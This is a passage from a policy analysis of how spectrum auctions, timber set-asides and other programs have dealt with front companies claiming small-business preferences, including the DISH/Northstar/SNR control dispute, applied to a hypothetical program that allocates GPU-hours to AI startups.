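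The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, has faced this problem since the 1990s. Congress has required it to auction most spectrum licenses since 1993. According to the *Brief for Respondents* (2016), which the FCC filed in a lawsuit over small-business discounts, the law directs the agency to avoid excessive concentration and to spread licenses among many kinds of applicants, including small businesses and rural phone companies. A plain auction can undermine these goals because a large carrier may bid for a license partly to keep it from a competitor. The law also directs the FCC to recover some of the spectrum's value for the public and to prevent "unjust enrichment", so the agency must help small bidders without rewarding large ones that pose as small.

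The FCC has helped small businesses and other designated entities in three main ways: reserving some lots for them, giving them bidding credits that take a percentage off a winning bid, and letting winners pay in installments over several years. At first it also gave preference to firms owned by women or members of minority groups, but it stopped after a 1995 Supreme Court ruling on affirmative action. Since then, eligibility has depended mostly on revenue, which a newly registered company doesn't have.

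### The C block and the cost of easy credit

The FCC combined closed lots with loans in its 1996 C-block auction of mobile phone licenses, in which only entrepreneurs and small businesses could bid. According to an FCC order on the aftermath, 90 bidders won 493 licenses and could pay 90% of the price over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Some bid up to three times what large carriers had paid in the earlier A and B blocks.

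Terms like these encourage high bids. Suppose a company wins a license for $100 million and puts down $10 million. If the license turns out to be worth $150 million, the company keeps the gain. If it turns out to be worth $45 million, the company still owes $90 million and does better to default, so the government bears most of the loss. A bidder that intends to pay in full can't bid as high as one that plans to default if the license loses value.

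In March 1997 the FCC suspended the winning bidders' payments. Later that year it rejected proposals to change the winning prices dramatically, but offered more modest relief. NextWave Telecom, one of the winners, filed for bankruptcy in June 1998, owing the government $4.7 billion (Mark, *FCC to Grant Full Refunds on NextWave Auction*, 2002). Nextel, a large carrier, offered $2.1 billion for NextWave's 95 licenses, still more than a bankruptcy judge thought they were worth, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless.

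The FCC canceled the licenses in January 2000 because NextWave had missed its installments. RCR Wireless quoted a critic who had no sympathy for the company because a rival, US AirWaves, had withdrawn from the 1996 auction over the same rules NextWave was trying to escape. The FCC then resold the spectrum for $16 billion while NextWave continued its court fight. In November 2002 the FCC offered the new buyers refunds, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law had barred the agency from revoking the licenses.

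None of these problems required a front company. All but two of the bidders in the 1996 auction qualified as small businesses, according to another FCC order, and NextWave paid in full for the licenses it bought in two other blocks, where it had no installment plan. Small firms with modest ambitions also failed. RCR Wireless described a bidder named Coffin who won three licenses in rural Kansas, sold a local telephone company to make some of the payments and still went bankrupt. Better checks on who controlled the bidders would have done little to help Coffin or the FCC.

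### The Gabelli case

Large companies also wanted the reserved licenses. Nextel openly asked the FCC for designated-entity status so it could bid in C-block auctions, and the FCC refused. Federal prosecutors later accused the Wall Street money manager Mario Gabelli of getting into such auctions by deception.

*United States Recovers $130 Million in Civil Damages from Mario Gabelli* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2006) describes a civil complaint against Gabelli and 38 affiliated companies and people over eight FCC auctions from 1995 to 2000. Some of these auctions admitted only small or very small businesses, and others gave them credits and favorable financing. Gabelli's companies would not have qualified. The government alleged that his friends and relatives served as officers of businesses that existed only on paper, in order to certify that these businesses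 met the FCC's rules. The officers allegedly included a former aerobics instructor, the caretaker of Gabelli's vacation home, a retired professional basketball player and a relative who did not know what "spectrum" was or what "FCC" stood for. The government said that none had relevant experience and that Gabelli and his companies always kept control. On several occasions, the licenses were sold to third parties at a substantial profit.

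R.C. Taylor III had started the lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The government took up the case and settled it in July 2006 for $130 million. Taylor was entitled to $32.2 million of that, about a quarter. The allegations never went to trial, and neither Gabelli nor any of the affiliated parties admitted wrongdoing.

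If the government's allegations were accurate, the fronts got through eight auctions in five years, and a whistleblower did more to expose them than the FCC's own checks. By the government's account, they were also much cheaper than the $300,000 assumed in the running example for a convincing small company, because an acquaintance's signature was enough and costs almost nothing. An official who interviewed the supposed founders would have caught the relative within minutes, although a controller who expected interviews would have chosen somebody else.

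### What preferences cost the seller

Giving small bidders a discount can raise the seller's revenue. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, set out three possible outcomes when a small bidder with a discount competes against a large one. To illustrate them, suppose a startup would pay at most $1.5 million for a million GPU-hours and a large developer would pay $2.5 million. Without a discount, the developer wins and pays $1.5 million. With a 25% credit, the startup can bid $2 million, so the developer has to pay that much and the program earns $500,000 more. If the developer would pay only $1.8 million, however, the startup wins and pays 75% of that, or $1.35 million. The program then earns $150,000 less, and the hours go to the bidder that values them less. In the third case, the startup would have won without the credit, so the credit only reduces what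 it pays.

A credit makes money for the seller when large bidders are much stronger than small ones and still win most of the time. Ayres and Cramton (1996), in *Deficit Reduction through Diversity*, found this in an FCC auction of paging licenses with large credits for firms owned by women and members of minority groups. They estimate that the preferences raised the government's revenue by $45 million because established companies had to bid harder. In a shorter article, they compare that auction with an FCC sale of similar licenses a few months earlier, which had much smaller preferences. After subtracting the cost of the credits and cheap loans, revenue was still 5%, or $15 million, higher in the auction with larger credits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since bidders may have valued paging licenses more by then for other reasons. Revenue also can't show whether the favored firms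 ran their own businesses, because a front that bids hard drives up prices as much as a real newcomer does.

One study of Auction 35, which began in December 2000 and included NextWave's canceled licenses, focuses on fronts. By then the FCC had decided to let large carriers bid, as Gregson reported in *FCC opens re-auction to big firms* (2000), but only on some licenses. It split the C-block licenses into smaller ones and opened two out of three to everyone in the larger markets, and one out of three in the rest. Small bidders got credits of 15% or 25% on the open licenses and none on the closed ones.

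Cramton, Ingraham and Singer (2008), in *The Effect of Incumbent Bidding in Set-Aside Auctions*, use prices from the two halves of the sale to estimate what would have happened if incumbents had stayed out of the closed lots. They conclude that one incumbent bid there through a front, Alaska Native, and that this let it win more licenses at lower prices. ("Front" is the economists' description, not a court's.) A bidder with access to both halves can buy wherever the price is lower, while real newcomers face a rich rival in the only lots reserved for them. A front therefore takes an award and also raises the price for the newcomers who do win.

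Athey and colleagues have the best data for comparing closed lots with discounts. They studied US Forest Service timber auctions in California from 1982 to 1989. Of these, 1,167 were open to all and 163 were set aside for firms with no more than 500 employees, the same limit as in Canada's compute fund. The small firms were mostly loggers and the large ones mills. To prevent pass-throughs, the Forest Service required small winners to process all but a specified fraction of the timber themselves or resell it to other small businesses.

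The Forest Service gave no discounts, so the economists simulated them. They used the sealed bids in open sales to estimate how much each type of firm valued the timber, and the number of firms that showed up to estimate the cost of taking part, about $15,800 in the median sale. The model's predictions for the set-aside sales, which they had left out of the estimation, came within 2% of the average price and 5% of the number of bidders. This demanding test makes the simulated discounts easier to believe.

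The set-asides reduced revenue by about 5% and the total value created by the sales by 17%. Revenue would have fallen by 30% if more small firms hadn't entered once the mills were excluded. A 6% subsidy for small firms in every sale would have got them as much timber as the set-asides did. Prices would have been 4% higher than under the actual policy, and total value 2% higher. Large firms would have lost less than 2% of their profit.

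Better-chosen set-asides could nearly match the subsidy. When the economists picked the 197 sales in which excluding the mills would do the least damage, total value was almost the same, though revenue was 3% lower and small firms' profits were 11% lower. Reserving the smallest tracts did worse than the existing program. Small firms already won most of those tracts, so it took 469 reserved sales to get them a similar volume of timber. A compute program that reserved only small allocations for newcomers could have the same problem if large developers did not want those allocations anyway.

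These results carry over to compute only in part. A 6% subsidy in this study means a small winner pays its bid divided by 1.06. The FCC's 25% credit is equivalent to a 33% subsidy, well above the highest level simulated, 20%. A large developer that can't find enough chips may outbid a startup by far more than a mill outbids a logger, and a 6% subsidy would then change very little. Set-asides also guarantee newcomers a minimum share. Athey and colleagues found this guarantee nearly worthless over 1,330 sales, over which luck evens out, but they acknowledge that it may matter in a one-off sale such as a spectrum auction. An annual sale of 50 blocks of compute is closer to a spectrum auction.

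The model also doesn't include bidders who cheat. The economists dropped nine set-aside sales in which large mills had bid, presumably under exceptions to the rules. A mill that won reserved timber through a front company would have improved the results by their measure, because the timber would have gone to the firm that valued it most.

### Canada's reserved licenses

In Canada's national spectrum auction of 2008, Industry Canada (2008), the department then in charge of spectrum, reserved 40 of 105 megahertz for new entrants. Fifteen companies won 282 licenses for almost C$4.3 billion. Four of the fifteen had names like 6934579 Canada Inc., from which an outsider could not identify the owner. The department checked ownership and control before issuing licenses, mainly to make sure that the winners were Canadian. It did so only after the bidding, and it warned that the check might take several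 months.

Seven years later, two of the entrants gave up their licenses. Industry Canada (2015) let Shaw, a cable company, transfer 18 of them to Rogers, a national carrier. Rogers kept two and passed the other 16 to WIND Mobile, another entrant from 2008. A third entrant, Mobilicity, needed money to pay its creditors, and its ten licenses also went to Rogers and then to WIND, which gave Rogers some of its own spectrum in exchange. Some of the spectrum had still not been used to serve customers. The department argued that the deal would strengthen competition by giving WIND enough spectrum for faster service, and that may well be right. But an incumbent had also obtained spectrum from newcomers openly, with official approval and without a front, because it was still in the market when they needed to sell.

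A second Canadian set-aside, in March 2015, shows how much a front could gain. The government reserved one 30-megahertz block for newcomers and opened two 10-megahertz blocks to everyone, RCR Wireless reported in *Canada AWS-3 spectrum auction lasts 1 day, generates $1.67B in total bids*. Two national carriers, Telus and Bell, paid C$2.01 billion for the open blocks, and three smaller companies paid C$98 million for reserved licenses, according to Industry Canada's official results (2015). Per megahertz, the reserved spectrum cost about one-thirtieth as much. WIND got its share at the reserve price because its insolvent rival Mobilicity had dropped out, according to Connectivity Business.

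Closed lots aren't always cheap, as the C block showed. Their price depends on how many eligible bidders take part and how much money they can raise. When few eligible bidders can raise much, an ineligible company has more to gain from using a front, and the real newcomers don't have the money to outbid it.

### The 2015 cap on credits

Until 2015, the FCC's credits were a percentage of the winning bid, with no upper limit. In an auction that ended in January 2015, two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, claimed about $3.3 billion in credits on $13.3 billion of winning bids, according to the FCC's *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025). The 25% credit was for "very small businesses" with average revenue of no more than $15 million a year. The FCC later denied the credits because it found that the satellite television company DISH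 controlled both companies.

In July 2015 the FCC voted 3–2, along party lines, to change its rules, RCR Wireless reported. *Updating Competitive Bidding Rules* (2015) caps the total discount that any one bidder can receive in an auction. The FCC sets the cap for each auction, but never below $25 million. According to the FCC, a $25 million cap would have left 95%, 98% and 73% of small bidders in three earlier auctions with their full discount. For a large auction of television frequencies in 2016, the FCC set the cap at $150 million, so a bidder with a 25% discount kept all of it until its bids passed $600 million.

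A cap can be applied without judging who controls whom, so it limits the damage from fronts that reviewers miss. The FCC called it a "backstop" for this reason. With a cap of $25 million each, Northstar and SNR could have claimed at most $50 million, or 1.5% of what they did claim. Even a cap of $150 million each would have reduced the total by more than 90%. The FCC also barred parties under common control from bidding on separate applications, with a narrow exception for rural partnerships, and prohibited most joint bidding, to stop controllers from multiplying the cap by adding companies.

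Council Tree Investors, an investment firm whose principals had held an indirect stake in Northstar, sued over the cap, arguing that it would hurt competition and leave more licenses with the biggest carriers. A federal appeals court upheld the cap in 2017. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Council Tree Investors, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), the FCC had kept a significant credit program, looked at data suggesting that small firms would still take part, and changed other rules in their favor.

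### From $3.3 billion to $541,250

In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 more licenses in the same frequency bands. Northstar and SNR had defaulted on nearly all of them. The FCC's *Auction 113* (2026) reports gross bids of $3.57 billion and credits of $541,250. The table compares the two sales.

| | Auction 97 (2014–15) | Auction 113 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses sold | 1,611 | 200 |
| Winning bidders | 31 | 7 |
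| Net bids | $41.3 billion | $3.57 billion |
| Credits | $3.3 billion claimed by two bidders, later denied | $541,250 in total |
| Share of qualified bidders claiming a small or rural credit | 53% | 41% |
| Share of winners claiming one | 48% | 29% |

Only two winners used a credit in 2026. The FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026) shows that Blue Ridge Wireless II saved $522,500 on one license and Citizens Band License Company saved $18,750 on another. The FCC was still going to check their eligibility, according to its *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), but even if neither company qualified, the abuse of credits in this auction would total $541,250.

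This can't be attributed to the 2015 rules, because too much else had changed. Auction 113 was small, and a few expensive licenses dominated it. Verizon alone bid $3.16 billion, and its purchases included New York, Chicago and Boston, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*. A genuinely small firm could not have afforded those cities with a 25% discount under any rules. DISH's new owner, EchoStar, also had a different aim this time and claimed no discount. The FCC's default rules made Northstar and SNR liable if the licenses sold for less than before, and Fierce Network reports that EchoStar basically kept bidding until the total was high enough to avoid the penalty.

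The cap can't have reduced the two small winners' credits, since both were far below $25 million. It may have deterred someone from setting up a front company, but so may the eight years that DISH's companies spent in court trying to keep their discounts. The auction results can't separate these two effects, and there was no parallel auction under the old rules for comparison.

The eight auctions between these two are more informative. The FCC points out that bidders with small-business or rural credits made up 46% to 79% of the winners in each of them, compared with 42% in Auction 97 once Northstar and SNR no longer count as small. This is decent evidence that the new rules did not scare small firms away, but poor evidence that small firms got much spectrum, because a count of winners doesn't measure how much they won. In Auction 113, small firms were 29% of the winners but accounted for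 only 0.06% of the gross bids.

### What each form would mean for 50 million GPU-hours

In the hypothetical compute program, the form of the preference changes s, the amount a front saves compared with buying the same hours on the market. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of $2.74 an hour, a $300,000 front, a $1 million fine and a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

| Form of preference | Saving on a million hours | Expected gain from one front |
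|---|---|---|
| Free award | $2.74 million | $1.69 million |
| Two-thirds of the cost repaid, as in Canada | $1.83 million | $960,000 |
| Closed auction that clears at half the market price | $1.37 million | $600,000 |
| 25% bidding credit | $685,000 | $48,000 |
| 15% bidding credit | $411,000 | −$171,000 |

The break-even saving is still $625,000, or about 23% of the market price. The FCC's larger credit would be just above that level and its smaller one well below it. But if the program can't collect from the fronts it catches, even a 15% credit earns a cheat $111,000.

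A credit also costs the public much less. A 25% credit would cost $34 million if newcomers bought all 50 million hours, while giving the hours away forgoes $137 million. But a credit does little for a startup without cash, since the average British request would still cost $688,000 after the discount. And when providers have sold out, newcomers can't use a discount on hours that a large developer has already bought. A closed auction at least guarantees that the hours go to applicants eligible on paper.

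A program that runs a closed auction should set a reserve price, in case too few real newcomers turn up. The reserve price would have to be about $2.12 an hour, 77% of the market price, to remove the incentive for fronts altogether, but that would also remove most of the benefit to honest startups. A lower reserve price is defensible, but the program would have to spend an amount equal to part of the lost revenue on checking applicants.

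Installment loans are the worst way to help startups that are short of cash buy compute, because used hours can't be repossessed. The FCC's licenses still existed after NextWave stopped paying for them, although it took years of litigation to settle who owned them. A startup that puts 10% down on a million hours, uses them and then fails leaves the program with an unpaid bill of $2.47 million. A dishonest applicant could do this on purpose and claim it was an ordinary business failure. Billing monthly as the hours are released would give startups some of the same relief and limit the program's exposure to about $228,000 at any time.

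A cap is useful with any of these forms, but it works best with a credit. Without a cap, a front that bought 10 million hours at a 25% discount would save $6.85 million. If the program capped credits at $625,000 per applicant, an honest startup could still get the full 25% discount on about 912,000 hours, nearly three times the average British request. With free hours, the limit had to be 228,000 hours.

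This calculation assumes that every front costs $300,000 to build. A corporate group that already owns several small companies with real staff pays almost nothing for an extra applicant, and under the same cap it could expect to gain $300,000 from each one. The FCC's ban on separate applications under common control addresses this case, but officials can enforce such a ban only if they know which companies share a controller.

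## Testing who controls an applicant

The FCC found in August 2015 that DISH controlled both Northstar and SNR, and it defended that finding for almost seven more years. At the application deadline for the 2014–15 auction, SNR was fourteen days old and Northstar was eight. Neither had officers, directors or revenue, but together they won 43.5% of the licenses. DISH held an indirect 85% stake in each and had annual revenue of more than $13 billion.

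Under the FCC's attribution rule, the revenue of anyone who controls an applicant counts as the applicant's own. If DISH was in control, the two companies' revenue was almost 900 times the $15 million limit for the 25% discount. Whoever holds a majority of the voting shares usually controls a company. The applicants described DISH's interest as "non-controlling", so the FCC had to read the contracts to find out who had de facto control.

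### Six factors and the contract terms behind them

The FCC used six factors from a 1963 case, *Intermountain Microwave*. In *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. FCC* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed how the agency had applied them.

The FCC first examined who ran the companies from day to day. Each had signed a management agreement that put DISH in charge of network construction, marketing, record keeping and contract negotiations. The companies had to consult DISH on every important part of their business plans, and DISH could limit their owners' pay if it believed they were ignoring it. To dismiss DISH as manager, they had to either prove a material breach in a long process that ended in arbitration, or give a year's notice and repay billions of dollars in loans at a higher interest rate.

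The contracts gave the small companies "ultimate control" over staff, but their budgets were too small to employ enough people to supervise DISH. The companies also needed DISH's permission to pay anyone more than $200,000 a year, which gave DISH a veto over most plausible candidates for chief executive.

The next factor was whether the companies could freely use their own facilities. They had none yet, but their contracts promised "unfettered use" of future equipment. The contracts also ruled out any service incompatible with DISH's, and DISH had not yet chosen its technology. The judges accepted the FCC's finding on this factor but called its reasoning "relatively thin", because small carriers usually have to match a larger partner's equipment and the FCC itself had encouraged compatibility.

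The financial evidence was stronger. DISH supplied about 98% of the money for the winning bids and agreed to provide all later funding. Neither company could borrow more than $25 million from anyone else, a trivial amount for a company that has to build a national network.

Although the contracts divided profits by ownership share, which looks ordinary, the companies had to repay DISH's loans before they could keep any profit, and they were unlikely to finish repaying them for years.

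Finally, the FCC looked at who made the main policy decisions. It found that DISH decided which technology the companies would use, how many licenses they would hold, when they would build, when they might sell and how they would bid.

The judges noticed that these contracts promised independence on each of the six factors in general clauses but took it away in specific ones. An official who reviews a compute applicant should therefore give little weight to a statement that the founders "retain full control" and look for clauses that let somebody else refuse them money, staff or a sale.

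The companies' behavior in the auction also counted against them. In round 238, SNR withdrew a bid that had been leading since round 77, which made it liable for an $11 million penalty. In the next round, Northstar took the lead for the same license at $11 million less. SNR's other owners lost money so that Northstar's other owners could save money, and the two companies had no joint business that would explain the favor. DISH owned 85% of both companies, so the switch made no difference to it. The FCC found no breach of its bidding rules, but legal conduct can still be evidence of control.

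### A sale that the small companies could hardly refuse

The FCC had a second, independent reason for its finding. In a 1994 order, it had warned that an investor takes control of a small company if the deal's terms force the company to sell itself to that investor.

Northstar and SNR each had a put option, the right to make DISH buy them out. They could use it only during one 30-day window, five years after receiving their licenses. DISH would then forgive their loans and pay the owners a guaranteed return. If they let the window pass, they had about two more years to repay billions of dollars. They could not borrow that much elsewhere, and for ten years they could not sell the business to anyone else without DISH's consent.

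After five years, the FCC's rules let a small company that had bought licenses at a discount sell them to a large one without a penalty, and this timing also suited DISH.

A put option normally protects a small investor, so a reviewer who read only that clause might have taken it as a sign of independence. It became a means of control only when combined with the loan dates, the borrowing limit and the restriction on other buyers.

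### The case for Northstar and SNR

The companies had three serious arguments, and one of them won part of the case in 2017.

The companies' applications disclosed DISH's investment, and the FCC accepted that they had not lacked candor. It let them keep the licenses if they paid full price. A compute program could reasonably draw the same distinction, treating a disqualifying contract as an eligibility mistake if the applicant disclosed it and as probable fraud if the applicant concealed it. The applicant would be ineligible in both cases.

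The companies had also copied terms that FCC staff had approved before. Cricket, a mobile carrier, had owned 85% of a small bidder called Denali Spectrum, and Cingular had owned 85% of another, Salmon PCS. Staff granted discounts to both with a single word and no explanation. Denali's contracts contained the same $200,000 pay limit and a stricter limit on outside loans than DISH's, at $5 million.

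The D.C. Circuit held that unexplained staff decisions do not bind the commissioners. It also found real differences between the deals. Denali had to build a network only around Chicago and had fourteen years to repay its loans, compared with seven for DISH's partners. Cricket had the right, but no duty, to buy Denali. Salmon had a construction timetable, could hire other contractors at Cingular's expense if Cingular fell behind, and had three chances to sell. Denali and Salmon could plausibly have become working phone companies, whereas DISH's partners would have had to build a national network and earn billions from it within a few years.

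The third argument was that small firms cannot enter this industry without a large investor, and that large investors demand protection. The judges largely agreed, noting that cellular networks are far more complex than the microwave systems the FCC had in mind in 1963, and that FCC staff had often tolerated close supervision.

The court found that the FCC had been unfair in one respect. Northstar and SNR should have known that they might fail the control test, but the FCC had not warned them that they would get no chance to renegotiate their contracts. It had given another small company that chance in 2001. The court sent the case back so that Northstar and SNR could try to fix the contracts.

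The FCC objected that bidders would have little reason to follow the rules if they could negotiate after getting caught. The judges replied that the agency could refuse such negotiations in future, as long as it gave clear notice.

### The second denial

By June 2018 the companies had rewritten their agreements. They expected FCC staff to negotiate the details with them, but the agency only let them submit and defend new contracts. In November 2020 it denied the discounts again. The D.C. Circuit's *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) gives the result for each factor.

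| Factor | Change in the 2018 agreements | FCC's view in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Management agreements ended, but old business plans stayed in force | Not fully resolved |
| Hiring and pay | Companies could hire and pay as they liked | Resolved |
| Use of facilities | DISH lost its say over technology | Resolved |
| Funding | Fixed limit on unsecured outside debt removed, but DISH could veto any significant debt | DISH still dominant |
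| Profits | Loans cut to $500 million per company, and the rest became preferred shares with dividends of at least 8% | DISH still likely to receive them |
| Policy decisions | Fewer vetoes overall, but a new one over leasing licenses | DISH still dominant |

The companies had fixed the most visible problems but not the financial ones. DISH had a limited duty to lend and could block large loans from others, so neither company could pay for a network without DISH's approval. Leasing licenses to other carriers, which the companies' own expert had recommended, would have been another way to earn money, but the new contracts let DISH refuse a lease "for any reason or no reason".

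The companies also remained under pressure to sell. They now had two 90-day windows, starting in 2020 and 2021, in which they could sell to DISH at a guaranteed profit. The FCC required them to serve 40% of the population in their license areas by a 2021 deadline, and their loans were due in 2025. If either company sold itself to anyone else, it would immediately owe DISH billions.

The new contracts were also suspiciously alike. Northstar had owed DISH about $1.8 billion more than SNR had, yet both reduced their loans to exactly $500 million. The companies said they made similar changes because they had received identical criticism. That explains why both rewrote the same clauses, but not why they reduced their loans to the same amount.

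The court agreed with the companies that the FCC was wrong to call them "locked in" to the old business plans, which had lapsed by 2020. The mistake made no difference because the FCC does not need all six factors to find control.

The companies argued again that they had lacked fair notice. They had removed the management agreements, and the FCC had never denied a discount to a company without one. Staff had also approved another bidder with restrictive contracts, Advantage Spectrum, after the 2015 decision. The judges answered that notice is fair if a party can work out the standard from public rules and decisions. The 1994 order described a forced sale that involved no management agreement, and by 2018 the companies also had a full FCC decision and a court ruling about their own contracts. The judges gave these more weight than one unexplained staff approval.

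Late in 2020, DISH bought almost all of Northstar's common shares from its managing shareholders, and SNR's owners exercised their right to sell in 2021. Both sales fit the FCC's prediction, although losing the discount had removed one reason to keep the companies separate. The rulings are also limited proof of control, because the judges in both cases asked only whether the FCC's conclusion was reasonable. Another agency might reasonably have reached a different one.

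### The FCC's current rules

The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) sets out the rules for the June 2026 auction. The 25% discount is now for businesses with five-year average revenue of up to $20 million, and the 15% discount is for those with up to $55 million. The FCC adds together the revenue of the applicant, its affiliates, everyone who controls it and those controllers' affiliates. Affiliates include sister companies under the same controller.

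Officers and directors automatically count as controllers. The revenue of any other company they control matters, but their personal wealth does not. If Canada's compute fund adopted this approach, a developer with 3,000 employees could no longer qualify through a subsidiary with 30.

Under a separate rule, the FCC adds an investor's revenue to the small company's if the investor holds an interest of at least 10% and has an agreement to use more than 25% of a license's capacity during the first five years. Options and debt securities count toward the 10%. The FCC applies the rule to each license separately, so a company can lose the discount on one and keep it on the rest.

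This rule would work well for compute because hours are easy to count. In the hypothetical program with awards of a million GPU-hours, an investor with a 10% stake could use up to 250,000 of them. If the investor used more, the program would add the investor's staff and revenue to the startup's, and a large investor would make the startup ineligible. But the FCC's 25% limit is probably too generous for a free award. Those 250,000 hours are worth $685,000 at the October price, so a program might set the limit at 5% or zero.

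Entities under common control still may not file separate applications. Each applicant must disclose direct and indirect ownership interests of 10% or more, and describe every agreement about the licenses, including unwritten ones if the parties have agreed on all the main terms. The applicant certifies these disclosures under penalty of perjury. A false certification can lead to fines, loss of licenses, a ban from future auctions or criminal prosecution.

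The FCC usually publishes the information that supports a claim for a discount. In the DISH case, eight parties, including rival bidders and nonprofit groups, read the filings and objected. The FCC dismissed six of the objections because those parties had not taken part in the auction. A compute program would do better to accept objections from anyone, since an engineer or a rejected startup may know who actually controls a winning applicant. It could redact technical plans and still publish owners, lenders and purchase rights.

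Applicants now get no chance to rewrite their contracts. The FCC says it has warned applicants of this before every auction since 2018 because of the 2017 ruling. Council Tree, the investment firm that challenged the cap on credits, called the policy a "sea change".

A strict rule suits a large auction better than a compute program for young companies. A founder with one lawyer may not realize that a standard investor veto is a problem. A program could allow one revision, with a short deadline, before it releases any compute hours. It would have to finish the review by then anyway, because it cannot take back used hours.

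### Simpler tests of ownership

The FCC's approach is slow. A seven-year dispute over compute would outlast the useful life of many of the chips. Other agencies use tests that rely more on presumptions or percentages.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which sets the size rules for federal contracts reserved for small firms, also adds the employees or revenue of a firm's affiliates to the firm's own. Two firms are affiliates if one has the power to control the other, even if it never uses that power. A minority shareholder who can block ordinary board decisions may therefore count as a controller. The SBA also presumes that a firm is dependent on another if at least 70% of its revenue over three years came from that firm. A firm can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that it is new and has only had time to win a few customers.

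The presumption about revenue would help a compute program assess applicants that claim to be independent but have only one customer. It would be of little use for startups with no revenue, which may depend just as heavily on one investor. The program would need a similar presumption about funding.

The US Commerce Department has written a purely numerical test for export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American technology without a license. In September 2025 it issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company in which listed parties, alone or together, own 50% or more. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls it the "50% Affiliates Rule". BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*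 (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026.

A 50% ownership test would have settled the DISH case in minutes, because DISH owned 85% of both companies. It would also have excluded Denali and Salmon, whose investors owned 85% too, even though FCC staff had accepted both companies as independent. And it would miss a 30% investor that can veto every loan. The test is quick because it ignores contracts, so an investor can evade it by owning 49% and getting the rest of its control through an agreement.

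BIS took another approach in its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule came into force on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center may need a license to provide significant compute to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This test covers subsidiaries at any level of a corporate chain, but it depends on someone correctly identifying the ultimate parent.

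A compute program could combine these methods by rejecting any applicant in which large developers together own at least half, and reviewing the contracts of any other applicant if a large developer owns 10% or more of it or supplies most of its money. The ownership limit would occasionally exclude an applicant like Denali wrongly, but that is acceptable if the program has many more applicants than awards and little time to choose among them.

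### What an ownership register can prove

All these tests require officials to know who the owners are. In many countries, they can start with a register of beneficial owners.

The United States has mostly abandoned its register of company owners. Reporting to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the final rule, which made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. FinCEN also said it would delete the data it held on US persons. An American compute program therefore has to collect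 ownership information itself.

Britain, by contrast, has a public register of "people with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions. Since November 2025, these people and all directors have had to prove their identity. New directors must do so before a company can form, and people with significant control have fourteen days afterward.

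About 90% of live companies had complied after a year, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The identity checks had led to over 75,000 corrections to personal data and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reported the first prosecutions that September.

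These checks make it harder to invent a director or steal someone's identity. They also help officials detect sybil applicants by searching for one verified person behind several companies. But they prove only that the named person exists, not that this person controls the company. The relative of Mario Gabelli who allegedly did not know what "FCC" stood for could have passed an identity check with an ordinary passport.

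The 25% threshold also leaves a gap when four investors own exactly 25% each, because none of them has to register on the basis of shares. They may have to register because of their influence, but that depends on the company recognizing and admitting it. A lender with no shares but a veto over the budget is also easy to leave out. The number of companies that have complied is therefore a poor guide to how many entries name the real controller.

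An ownership register is most useful for checking what an applicant says elsewhere. If the application lists two owners and the register lists three, officials can ask about the discrepancy. If both list the same person, officials still need to read the contracts to find out who controls the applicant.

### Four questions for a compute applicant

The FCC's factors concern towers and licenses, but most have an equivalent in AI development. The table reduces them to four questions. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

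| Question | Documents to request | Sign of independence | Sign of outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investment and loan agreements, cloud credits, bank statements | Applicant can raise money and rent chips elsewhere | One party supplies nearly all the money and can block other sources |
| Who directs the training? | Management and service contracts, names of those who choose data and approve runs | Applicant's own staff can start, change or stop a run | An investor's staff run the project or must approve it |
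| Who holds the weights? | License, storage and access terms | Applicant can copy, move, sell or publish the model | An investor gets the model, or can stop others from using it |
| Who may buy the company? | Options, rights of first refusal, loan due dates | Several buyers are possible at a market price | One buyer has a guaranteed deal just before large debts fall due |

The question about weights has no exact counterpart in the 1963 list, but DISH's veto over leasing comes close. Licenses were Northstar's and SNR's main assets, and DISH could prevent the companies from earning money with them. A small AI developer's main asset is often a trained model, and an investor that can keep the model on its own servers has similar power.

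No single answer should decide whether an applicant is a front, since FCC staff accepted pay limits, borrowing limits and 85% stakes in earlier cases. Officials should ask what would happen if the founders disagreed with their largest backer. The company is probably independent if the founders could find other money, finish training and sell the result. If the backer could stop all three, the company is a front in practice, whatever the founders intended.

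#### A startup financed by a cloud company

The startup described earlier has 60 employees and has promised to train its models on the cloud of a company that owns 30% of its shares. Suppose this investor paid half in cash and half in cloud credits, and other investors together put in the same amount. The startup's engineers choose what to train. The startup can copy its weights to another provider, and the cloud company may match any offer the startup receives. The promise to use one cloud does restrict the startup, but it resembles the compatibility clause that the judges in the DISH case found to be a weak sign of control. The startup should qualify, as long as the promise still lets it use the public compute.

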